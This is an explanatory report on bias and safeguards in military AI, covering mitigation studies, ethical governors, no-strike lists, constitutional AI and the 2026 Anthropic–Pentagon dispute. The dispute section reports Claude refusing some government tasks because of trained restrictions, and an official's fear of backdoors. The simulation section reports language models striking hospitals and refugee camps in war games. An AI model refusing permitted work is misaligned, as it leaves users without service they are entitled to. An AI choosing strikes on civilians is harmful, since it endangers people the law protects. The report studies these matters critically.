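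The researchers counted 52% of Llama-3.1's answers to questions of this kind as free of bias. When they told it to reason step by step and avoid bias, the figure rose to 83%. Prompts generally worked better than training. One safety-training method lowered Mistral's score from 81% to 47%, perhaps because it made the model more decisive and less likely to respond that the answer couldn't be known. Editing Llama-3.1's internal numerical values raised its score to 83% but lowered its accuracy on a reading test by 23 points.

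The scoring is generous, however, because it counts a reversed stereotype as free of bias. A model that always picked the wheelchair user as the productive one would score 100%. For an intelligence analyst, the only right answer would be "can't tell", because the reversed stereotype is also a guess.

Xu and colleagues found that asking Llama-3.1 to reconsider its answers raised its score from 52% to 83%, but other studies make the case for prompting look weaker. In *Self-Debias* (2026), a version of the same model lost an average of 9.5 points across a different set of tests when researchers prompted it to correct itself. Training it to correct itself raised its average from 52.3 to 81.5. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that no prompting strategy worked consistently across models to prevent their existing biases from carrying over. The wording of the prompt and the choice of test evidently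 matter a great deal, so a buyer should test whether an instruction to be fair works before relying on it as a safeguard.

A correction for one group can also harm another. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten models, each time targeting bias about gender, race, religion or profession. They scored each model on how coherent it remained and how evenly it chose between stereotypes and their opposites. The score for the targeted kind of bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, while scores for the other kinds worsened significantly in 31.5% of evaluations. Chand and colleagues suggest that models store these ideas in overlapping ways, so changing what a model associates with race also disturbs what it associates with religion.

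These percentages probably don't apply well to other models. The ten models were small, the larger ones among them coped better, and the test included only 78 items on religion. Critics have also questioned how well the test's stereotypes reflect real harm. But a team correcting one kind of bias in any model should measure the others before and after.

Replacing an older kind of classifier with a language model doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues asked language models to make the same predictions about income, credit and reoffending, with a few examples in the prompt. The gaps were much larger than with the established methods, which reduced them by a further 48% to 60% on average. Earlier studies had reported better results, partly because they tested on artificially equal numbers of people from each group and with each label. When Li and colleagues switched from equal numbers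 to the natural proportions in the income data, the gaps grew by 36% to 138%, depending on the measure.

Corrections to vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, have had similarly mixed results. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) reports that correcting the part of CLIP that processes images eliminated its measured gender gap in one test setting. In a second setting, a gap of 0.08 or 0.27 remained, depending on the method. In another model, PaliGemma2, most of the bias came from the text side, so a team would have to locate the bias separately in each model. Tan and colleagues tested two other corrections to CLIP and found little benefit. On celebrity photographs, one of them reduced the accuracy gap from 16.0 to 13.7 points but lowered accuracy for the worse-served group as well.

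### What the methods need and war seldom provides

In nearly all these experiments, researchers know the right answer and the group for each example, and the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. In war, all three conditions are often missing.

If the labels are wrong, a correction can equalize the measured error rates while the actual rates still differ. Suppose that intelligence records list 200 of the 1,000 people in a district as fighters, but 100 of those are civilians whom analysts misjudged. Developers set the software to flag 80% of recorded fighters and 5% of recorded civilians, the same rates as in a district with accurate records. In the district with faulty records, it flags 160 recorded fighters, 80 of whom are civilians, and 40 of the 800 recorded civilians. It therefore flags 120 of the 900 actual civilians, or 13.3%, but the developers would measure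 5% of civilians flagged in both districts. Retraining or moving the thresholds wouldn't reveal the difference, because every calculation uses the same faulty records.

It is also hard to establish which group each person belongs to. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the usual method for equalising error rates assumes developers know everyone's true group. An army may have no reliable record of the ethnicity, religion or disabilities of the people it films, and may have good reasons not to compile one. Groups also overlap. Software can be equally accurate for men and women, and for people with and without disabilities, but still fail more often for women with disabilities. Dividing people into smaller groups leaves fewer examples for estimating each group's error rate.

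Finally, base rates change as fighters and civilians move. In the earlier example, the software flagged 80% of fighters and 8.6% of civilians in a group that was 30% fighters, and 80% of its flags were right. Suppose most of the fighters leave and the base rate drops to 5%. With the same error rates, the software now flags 40 of 50 fighters and 81 of 950 civilians, so only 33% of its flags are right. If the other group's base rate is still 10%, its PPV is still 80%. The developers had equalised PPV between the groups, but it now differs even though the software has not changed. Reweighting has a similar weakness because its weights reflect the proportions in the old data.

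### Whether a partial correction still helps

Supporters of these methods can reply that an imperfect correction can still save lives, and that rejecting it because a gap remains would help nobody. Suppose that a people counter misses 20% of wheelchair users and a correction lowers this to 10% without affecting anyone else. In a town with 300 wheelchair users, the software would miss 30 of them instead of 60. If the correction worked only half as well in the field as in tests, the software would still find 15 people whom the old version missed.

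This reply is partly right, but it depends on the correction helping one group without hurting another. In Tan and colleagues' tests, common methods often failed to do that. A team has to compare every group's errors before and after the correction, using recent footage from where the system is used. It should also compare the corrected system with a well-tuned ordinary one. If some group does worse, the person responsible for the error limits has to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

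A correction can also increase total harm by encouraging wider use. Suppose that software wrongly flags 5% of the 10,000 civilians in an area, or 500 people. A correction lowers the rate to 3%, but commanders now consider the software fair and use it in two such areas, where it wrongly flags 600 people. The correction may still be worth making, but a lower error rate can't justify wider use by itself. An army should compare the corrected system with its other options, including not using the system at all.

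The reply also depends on being able to tell that harm has gone down. For a people counter, analysts can rewatch a sample of the video to check whether the software misses fewer people. For software that identifies fighters, a correction based on faulty records may shift errors from one group of civilians to another while every measured figure improves. An army can't know whether the correction protected anyone unless it can establish who the flagged people were.

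## Rules and refusals built into the running system

Developers who can't remove a detector's errors can still limit what the rest of the system does with its output. A weapon's software can block firing near a hospital, and a chatbot can decline to guess from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. People can read and check such rules far more easily than the numbers inside a trained model. But a rule relies on what the system has detected or looked up, so it fails when that information is wrong.

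### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design of this kind is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin described in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He took the name from the mechanical governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines from running too fast. Arkin's version is software that sits between the part of a robot that chooses an action and the weapon itself. It works in five steps:

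1. The robot's control software proposes to fire. The governor receives the proposal, the sensor data about the target and its surroundings, and details of the mission, such as the area where the robot may attack.
2. The governor retrieves the constraints that apply. Some come from the law of war and stay the same on every mission. Others come from the rules of engagement that commanders set for this one.
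3. It checks the prohibitions, such as a ban on firing at a religious site. A single violation leads to a veto.
4. It checks the obligations, such as an order to attack a particular enemy unit inside a particular area. If none applies, the governor vetoes the attack, so a robot without orders to fire doesn't fire.
5. It estimates the harm to civilians for each available weapon and firing position, and looks for the least harmful option that would still work. If even that option is too harmful for the target's military importance, it vetoes the attack.

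People can override the governor, but Arkin's design requires them to accept responsibility explicitly.

Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype in simulation. When a simulated drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, the governor blocked it from firing because of the location. The test showed that the logic worked, but not that a drone could tell fighters from mourners, since the simulation supplied that information.

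### Would such a robot obey the law better than a soldier?

Arkin argues for the governor partly by showing how badly soldiers can behave. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect. He argues that a robot wouldn't take revenge for a dead friend, and notes that people under stress fit new information into what they already expect. He claims only that robots might eventually do better than people, not that they would be perfect.

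The computer scientist Noel Sharkey replies that robots can't reliably tell civilians from fighters, and that the law doesn't define a civilian in terms a programmer could turn into code. He also regards proportionality as a human judgement that no one can reduce to a calculation. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch adds that emotion can restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. It imagines a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier might understand at once what was happening, whereas an autonomous weapon might register two armed people and a third running towards it.

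In *Responsible (use of) AI*, US Air Force Research Laboratory researchers Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023) object to the idea of an ethical machine, warning that describing AI as ethical encourages people to expect guaranteed good behaviour. Ethical judgement depends on the situation, the people involved and their culture, which the AI of the time handled poorly. AI has since become much better at interpreting context, but that doesn't affect their main recommendation that the people who design, test and use a system remain responsible for its ethical use.

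The disagreement is largely about why civilians die. The survey Arkin cites is about soldiers who knowingly mistreat people. A governor could prevent much of that, but it does much less about honest mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians, 20 deliberately and 80 because they misread the scene. A robot that never kills a civilian deliberately but makes 30% more mistakes would kill 104. With 30% fewer mistakes, it would kill 56. Arkin's claim therefore depends mostly on how well the robot perceives its surroundings, which the governor doesn't improve.

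### A perfect rule with an imperfect detector

The rule against attacking people who surrender shows how a detector's faults affect a rule that depends on it. Suppose 1,000 people surrender to a force that uses autonomous weapons. Of these, 80% raise their arms, and the detector recognises them 95% of the time. The other 20% use different gestures, such as waving a cloth or lying face down, and the detector recognises them half the time. The weapon's software always follows the rule, so it spares everyone the detector recognises as surrendering.

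| | Arms raised | Other gestures | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surrendering | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Recognised and spared | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| Not recognised | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Share the rule fails to protect | 5% | 50% | 14% |

The rule fails 140 people, and 100 of them come from the smaller group. If most people who use the other gestures share a culture or a disability, the outcome is biased. The rule mentions neither, so an inspector who read only the code would find nothing wrong with it.

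Engineers could cut the failures from 140 to 108 by raising the detector's success with raised arms from 95% to 99%. Raising its success with other gestures from 50% to 75% instead would cut the failures to 90, but the team would need examples of those gestures, which it is least likely to have.

A second detector might also help. If it also recognised half of the other gestures, and its errors were independent of the first one's, only 50 people in the smaller group would go unrecognised by both. But if the developers trained both detectors on the same footage, the two might miss the same 100 people.

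Another option is to change the default, so that the weapon would hold its fire unless it detected a hostile act, instead of firing unless it detected a surrender. Someone lying face down would then be safe even if the software didn't recognize the gesture as surrender. But this rule also needs a detector, and one that mistook a walking stick for a raised rifle would put people who use walking sticks at risk instead.

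### Monitors, boundaries and lists

Some rules avoid the hardest judgements by relying on things a machine can measure. A run-time monitor checks a finished system as it runs and intervenes when the system is about to cross a limit. Lyons and colleagues recommend monitors that change a model's inputs or outputs to enforce principles such as safety or limiting bias.

The US Air Force already uses an automatic safeguard of this kind to stop F-16 pilots from flying into the ground. If the system detects a dangerous combination of position, orientation and speed relative to the terrain, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to Lyons and colleagues.

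Bias is harder to monitor, because no instrument measures whether a person is a civilian. A monitor could suspend a threat detector that suddenly flagged five times as many people in one district as in the others. That would give analysts a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show whether the software was biased or fighters had moved in. The monitor would also miss bias present from the start if its designers took the first month's figures as normal.

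Geographic limits are simpler. Software compares the weapon's position and aim point with a boundary on a map and blocks any attack outside it. The software doesn't have to recognise anyone, so it protects people outside the boundary equally well whatever they look like. It doesn't protect people inside, including families who flee there after planners have drawn the boundary. A short time limit reduces that risk because less can change before the weapon switches off.

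Commanders can also restrict a weapon to certain types of target, such as tanks or incoming missiles. How much this helps depends on how narrowly the engineers define the type. In March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraq-Kuwait border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. An inquiry by Britain's Ministry of Defence found that one of the causes was that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad.

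A no-strike list is a database of places that a force must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Targeting software can measure the distance from a proposed aim point to each entry, then block the attack or refer the decision to a senior officer. This removes the need to recognise a hospital from the air, but someone has to keep the list correct. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases they checked still had the embassy at its old address.

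An accurate no-strike list protects a site only if the attacking forces consult it. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the list, but US military investigators found that the crew had taken off without the list loaded, and that headquarters staff who received the coordinates didn't realise they matched the hospital's. Software that blocked a weapon from arming without a current list would address the first failure, though commanders might resist it because it could also ground an aircraft that troops urgently needed.

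### Training language models on written principles

Developers can't write a separate rule for every request a language model might receive, so many train the model on general principles instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. The model answers a difficult request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that fits the principles better. Developers use those choices to train a scoring model, and the language model learns by trial and error to give answers that score well.

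Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan described the principles as including "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance" and respect for privacy and political freedom, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). In 2024, OpenAI published a related method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to work out which ones apply before it answers.

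A model trained in these ways can refuse a request or qualify its answer. If a user gives it only the names of two men and asks which one is a militant, it can reply that names don't show this. But unlike Arkin's governor, which runs the same check before every shot, the model has learned a tendency, so it may answer differently when the request is reworded.

Few studies separate the effect of the principles from that of other changes developers make between models. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) comes closest. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained one model on the public's list and a similar model on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well on language and mathematics. The content of the principles can therefore affect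 bias, but this comparison does not measure the effect of having principles at all, since both models had them.

Later results are mixed. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors on a test based on the company's written rules about objectivity. The older and newer models differed in many other ways, so the rules may account for only part of the reduction. In *Self-Debias*, self-correction training that resembles the first stage of constitutional AI reduced bias.

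Models trained to follow human values can still show bias on indirect tests. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues gave eight such models a version of the word-association tests that psychologists use on people. The models did well when asked openly about stereotypes, but still linked race with weapons and criminality. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) offers a possible explanation. In ambiguous contexts, the trained models it examined were less likely than models without this training to represent race internally, so whatever they had learned about avoiding racism may not have affected their answers.

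Training on principles probably reduces openly biased answers, but a model that passes a test for open bias may still have the associations. This matters for intelligence work, where few requests mention race or religion openly. A model is unlikely to refuse an analyst who asks for the five most suspicious people in a set of reports, and the same association between race and weapons could shape the list it returns. Newer models may do better than the older ones used in the experiments, but an army would need to run its own indirect tests to find out.

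### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers also restrict their models by contract. In 2026 these restrictions led to a public conflict between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. The commercial version of Claude had three safeguards: its training, software that could detect and sometimes stop harmful use, and a usage policy that customers had to accept.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had looser limits. Its monitoring software recorded risk scores but couldn't intervene, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The usage policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but only as a contract term. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the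 department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop them. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

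Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also believed that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law didn't anticipate. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. His argument about weapons concerned errors in general, which would include biased ones.

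The department held that the law, not a company's terms of service, should limit what the armed forces do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In a memo supporting the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to the restrictions.

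Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company didn't object to that use.

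The courts reached opposite results under the two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found it undisputed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. She also noted that the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

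On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. The majority pointed out that restrictions encoded in Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Lin's order describes one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version, and says Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The majority held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter under this law. It responded to the point about installed models by noting that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny.

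The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges noted that the department had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, despite the company's long record of advocating restrictions, and had acted against it only when negotiations failed. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

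The two courts' technical points are compatible. If Anthropic can't reach an installed model, the fear that it would switch Claude off during a battle has little basis. But a model can refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening, and the next version may refuse different tasks. The department can test for such refusals before it approves a version, though no test covers every request an officer might make under pressure.

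The designation under the 2018 law remained in force after the appeals ruling. Two weeks before that ruling, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

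### Who should own the rules

The dispute raises an objection to any supplier's rules, even good ones, because voters can hold elected leaders accountable for how the country fights, but not a company's executives. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the group's argument to the appeals court in support of the government. The group argued that officials accountable to the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter essential technology creates a risk even if it does not want to sabotage anything.

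*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how a supplier can gain this kind of influence without bad intent. It can put restrictions into the model or the contract, change the model in an update, or threaten to withdraw it. It may be the only party that knows why the model refused a request. Over time, officers may also start to plan around what the model will and won't do.

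Wei and Shu's remedy is to treat commercial models as replaceable parts. A state-controlled software layer would decide which model handles a task, apply the constraints, keep the records and require a person's approval before any action with serious consequences. Wei and Shu are promoting their own design and offer no experiment to show that it works. Still, separating the rules from the model has a practical advantage for both civilians and the state, because an army that changes supplier keeps its no-strike checks and its limits on errors.

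However, a ministry that controls the constraint layer can delete a rule that protects civilians as easily as it can add one, and probably in secret. A supplier may also know things about its model's failures that the buyer doesn't. Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a factual claim the department could have tested regardless of whether it accepted the company's right to impose terms. One way to address both concerns is for the supplier to disclose every restriction and known weakness before the sale, and for the state to decide, on the record, which uses to allow.

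A state-owned layer would also depend on what the model passes to it. If a model refuses to summarise a report, the layer can send the task to another model. But a rule against attacking homes won't trigger if the model writes the summary and leaves out a sentence about a family living in the building.

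## Testing for bias and the legal review of weapons

The requirement for the people counter included a test with "enough people from each group to support the result", and someone must decide how many that is. A bad detector can pass a test with too few people. Suppose a detector misses 10% of wheelchair users, when the limit is 5%. In a test with only 20 wheelchair users, it will miss one or none about 39% of the time, and so appear to meet the limit.

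### How many people a test needs

Testers begin by listing the groups an error could harm and the conditions that might make errors more likely, such as drone height, crowding, or parked cars that hide part of a body. They decide which errors to count, since two groups can have equal miss rates and very different rates of false alarms. They also write down the pass mark for each group before anyone runs the software, because a team that has already seen a 7% miss rate may well find reasons to accept it.

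The number of examples depends on how precisely the team wants to know the miss rate:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d².

Here p is the miss rate the team expects, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which means that the range a test produces will contain the true rate in about 95 tests out of 100. To measure a miss rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, the team needs

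1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² = 384.2,

or 385 examples. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many, about 1,537. These figures apply to each group separately. If wheelchair users make up 1% of a random sample, the sample must contain about 38,500 people to include 385 of them.

Showing that a detector meets a limit is harder than measuring its miss rate. If a test includes 385 wheelchair users and the detector misses 19, its measured miss rate is just under 5%, but its true rate could easily be 6% or 7%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below a 5% limit, the team can accept at most 11 misses, or 2.9%. This is strict on the supplier, because a detector with a true miss rate of 3% would fail about half the time. With four times as many examples, the same detector would pass about 99% of the time, so a supplier with a good product has a reason to pay for a bigger test.

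Frames of video are not independent examples. If the detector misses a woman in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next. For m frames of each person, the effective number of examples is roughly

number of frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where ρ (rho) measures how alike the results for one person are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the team has 385 frames that show 77 people five times each, and ρ is 0.5. The frames are worth only about 128 independent examples, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to about 5. A buyer should ask how many different people appeared in the test, and in how many places.

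### Combinations, repeated attempts and failures

Software can pass for each group overall and in each condition overall, yet fail for one group in one condition. The table shows invented results for a people counter with a 5% limit.

| People missed | In the open | Partly hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair and crutch users | 4 of 350 (1.1%) | 7 of 35 (20%) | 11 of 385 (2.9%) |
| Everyone else | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) | 13 of 665 (2.0%) | 48 of 4,165 (1.2%) |
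| Total | 39 of 3,850 (1.0%) | 20 of 700 (2.9%) | 59 of 4,550 (1.3%) |

The counter missed a fifth of the wheelchair and crutch users who were partly hidden, even though all the totals look safe. With only 35 examples, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 37%. Three groups, two levels of visibility and three drone heights make 18 combinations. To measure each one properly, the team would need 385 examples per combination, or 6,930 people in all.

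More comparisons also produce more false alarms. If a team runs 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of showing a gap that doesn't exist, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one. When a combination shows a gap, the team should test it again on new footage before retraining anything.

Retesting can also be abused. If a test wrongly passes a bad detector one time in twenty, a supplier who may try ten times, on fresh footage each time, has a 40% chance of at least one pass. The buyer should therefore see the results of every attempt. Recording the failures, with the footage, software version and conditions, also lets later testers look for patterns outside the listed groups, for instance that most of the people the software missed were carrying umbrellas.

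### Failures that must be very rare

For some errors, a limit of 5% is far too loose. A buyer might require a weapon to attack fewer than one in 1,000 of the people who surrender to it. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of n trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. The team therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the weapon meets the requirement. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4,750 trials in total.

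An army will struggle to find 3,000 surrenders. At the rate assumed earlier, one in every 10,000 clips of drone footage, it would have to search 30 million clips. It could hire actors to stage surrenders, but they would cover only the gestures in their script. Participants in SIPRI's workshop broadly agreed that using an autonomous weapon against people would be unlawful if it hadn't been equipped to recognise culturally specific ways of surrendering. Three thousand successful trials with raised arms would not show that a weapon can do this.

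### Language models in a simulated war

Testers can count the people a detector misses, but there is often no single right answer when a language model proposes military action. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured which targets models chose in a simulated air conflict. Each simulation had six unnamed nations, all controlled by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could take up to three of 30 possible actions, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Another model summarised the results before the next turn.

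The list included strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets (such as a hospital and a refugee camp) and five "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a railway station. The law has no dual-use category, because an object either is a military objective or isn't, but strikes on dual-use objects need careful judgements about proportionality. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, setting ten in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, and kept everything else the same.

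| | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Average strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Average strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

Civilian strikes were a small share of the 252 actions possible in each simulation, but the list clearly identified these targets as civilian, so the models weren't mistaking them for military ones. Llama was significantly more likely than the other two models to strike a civilian target at least once in a simulation. The number of civilian strikes differed significantly only between Llama and Gemini, and the models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes. Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, using three past attacks of the same kind. The average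 per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing each model on a single decision would have missed that rise.

Evidence of regional bias was weak. The number of civilian strikes did not differ significantly between regions. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini chose 1.8 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East, and Llama chose about 1.5 times as many in Eastern Europe. Most other regional differences could have been due to chance. Ten simulations per region are too few to rule out bias. If a model attacks civilians in three runs out of ten, its true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

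Half of the 30 actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The casualty figures are rough, and the study compares the models with one another, not with human officers. It also used public models rather than versions adapted for military use, and AI companies have since replaced all three with far more capable ones. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a model would do in a headquarters in late 2026. The method is still useful, because an army can rerun it on any model it is considering buying, with more repetitions and a less warlike list of actions. The army could also change the ethnicity or religion of the people near a target, which would test for bias more directly than changing the region.

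### What Article 36 requires

The law of war doesn't require an army to run these particular tests, but it can run them as part of the legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Under that article, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the state, not the manufacturer, even when the state buys a finished product. Lawyers generally take the review to cover the weapon's normal or expected use, not every conceivable misuse.

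The words "some or all" matter for systems that learn from data because they let a reviewer judge each use of a detector separately. She could approve it for finding warships at sea and forbid its use in a town.

The Protocol doesn't specify who should conduct the review, how, or whether anyone outside the government may read it. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre conduct the reviews. Sweden uses a committee with medical, technical and legal expertise. The United States isn't a party to the Protocol, but lawyers in its armed services have reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Few states have described their procedures publicly, and fewer publish results, so outsiders can't tell how often a review has stopped or changed a weapon.

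National reviews will remain the main formal check for some time, because opposition from the United States and Russia kept November's UN conference from mandating treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Does software that advises count as a weapon?

An autonomous weapon clearly falls under Article 36. Decision support software is a harder case, because the Protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method". One can argue that such software only informs people, as maps and binoculars do, and so doesn't need legal review either. On this view, the rules on attacks provide the safeguards, because they bind whoever makes the decision.

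The comparison with binoculars is weak for software like Maven, which nominates targets and lets a headquarters consider a thousand of them in a day. Even if the program isn't a weapon, using it to produce targets at that pace could count as a new method of warfare.

How people use the output is probably a better guide to whether software needs a legal review than whether it is attached to a weapon. Software that nominates targets or estimates civilian casualties should be reviewed, because a fault in it can lead to an unlawful attack, while software that schedules truck repairs need not be. The people counter would need a review, since leaving it out would exempt the kind of system in which overlooking civilians is the greatest danger. A state that reads Article 36 more narrowly can still review such software as a matter of policy.

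### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense has a separate policy for autonomy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions. Besides the ordinary legal review, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them.

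According to Breaking Defense (2023), the rewrite expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added ethical principles, a flowchart of the approval decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The principles include the 2020 commitment to minimise unintended bias, which gives a reviewer grounds to ask about bias, but the directive sets no error limit for any group.

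The word "appropriate" does not give testers a pass mark either, so they must take one from somewhere else. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. This is a fair reason not to write one rule for both a missile defence battery and a drone over a town.

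How the department classifies a weapon affects how closely officials examine it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, generally don't need the senior approvals. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then search for individual tanks. A broad reading of "group" would let a weapon that relies heavily on its own target recognition avoid the extra scrutiny, during which officials could ask whom it might mistake for a target.

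Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out other gaps in the directive, which allows waivers and doesn't apply to the CIA, an agency that has played an active part in drone strikes. The organisation asked the department to limit waivers and make the reviews transparent.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline had passed by late September, but the government had not published a new version, as Tan (2026) noted in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The 2023 text was therefore still the latest public version.

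The memorandum mentions bias only to say that agencies must not use AI to "embed ideological bias". Its provisions on testing are more helpful. They require AI for national security to be reliable and robust, and define robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Testers could reasonably argue that a detector isn't robust if it fails for wheelchair users or in a neighbouring province. Defence and intelligence officials also had to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI within 120 days. If those methods require separate results for each group, they could do more to reduce bias than a new principle would.

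September's Geneva talks suggest that the rules may loosen. Citing The Washington Post, Tan reports that on the last day, American and Russian diplomats removed wording that would have required weapons to work predictably and reliably. They also removed a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, which IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports, drawing on the same investigation. Several of the deleted provisions resemble parts of the 2023 directive. But the deletions don't show what the update will contain, because a government may reject an international commitment and still keep the rule at home.

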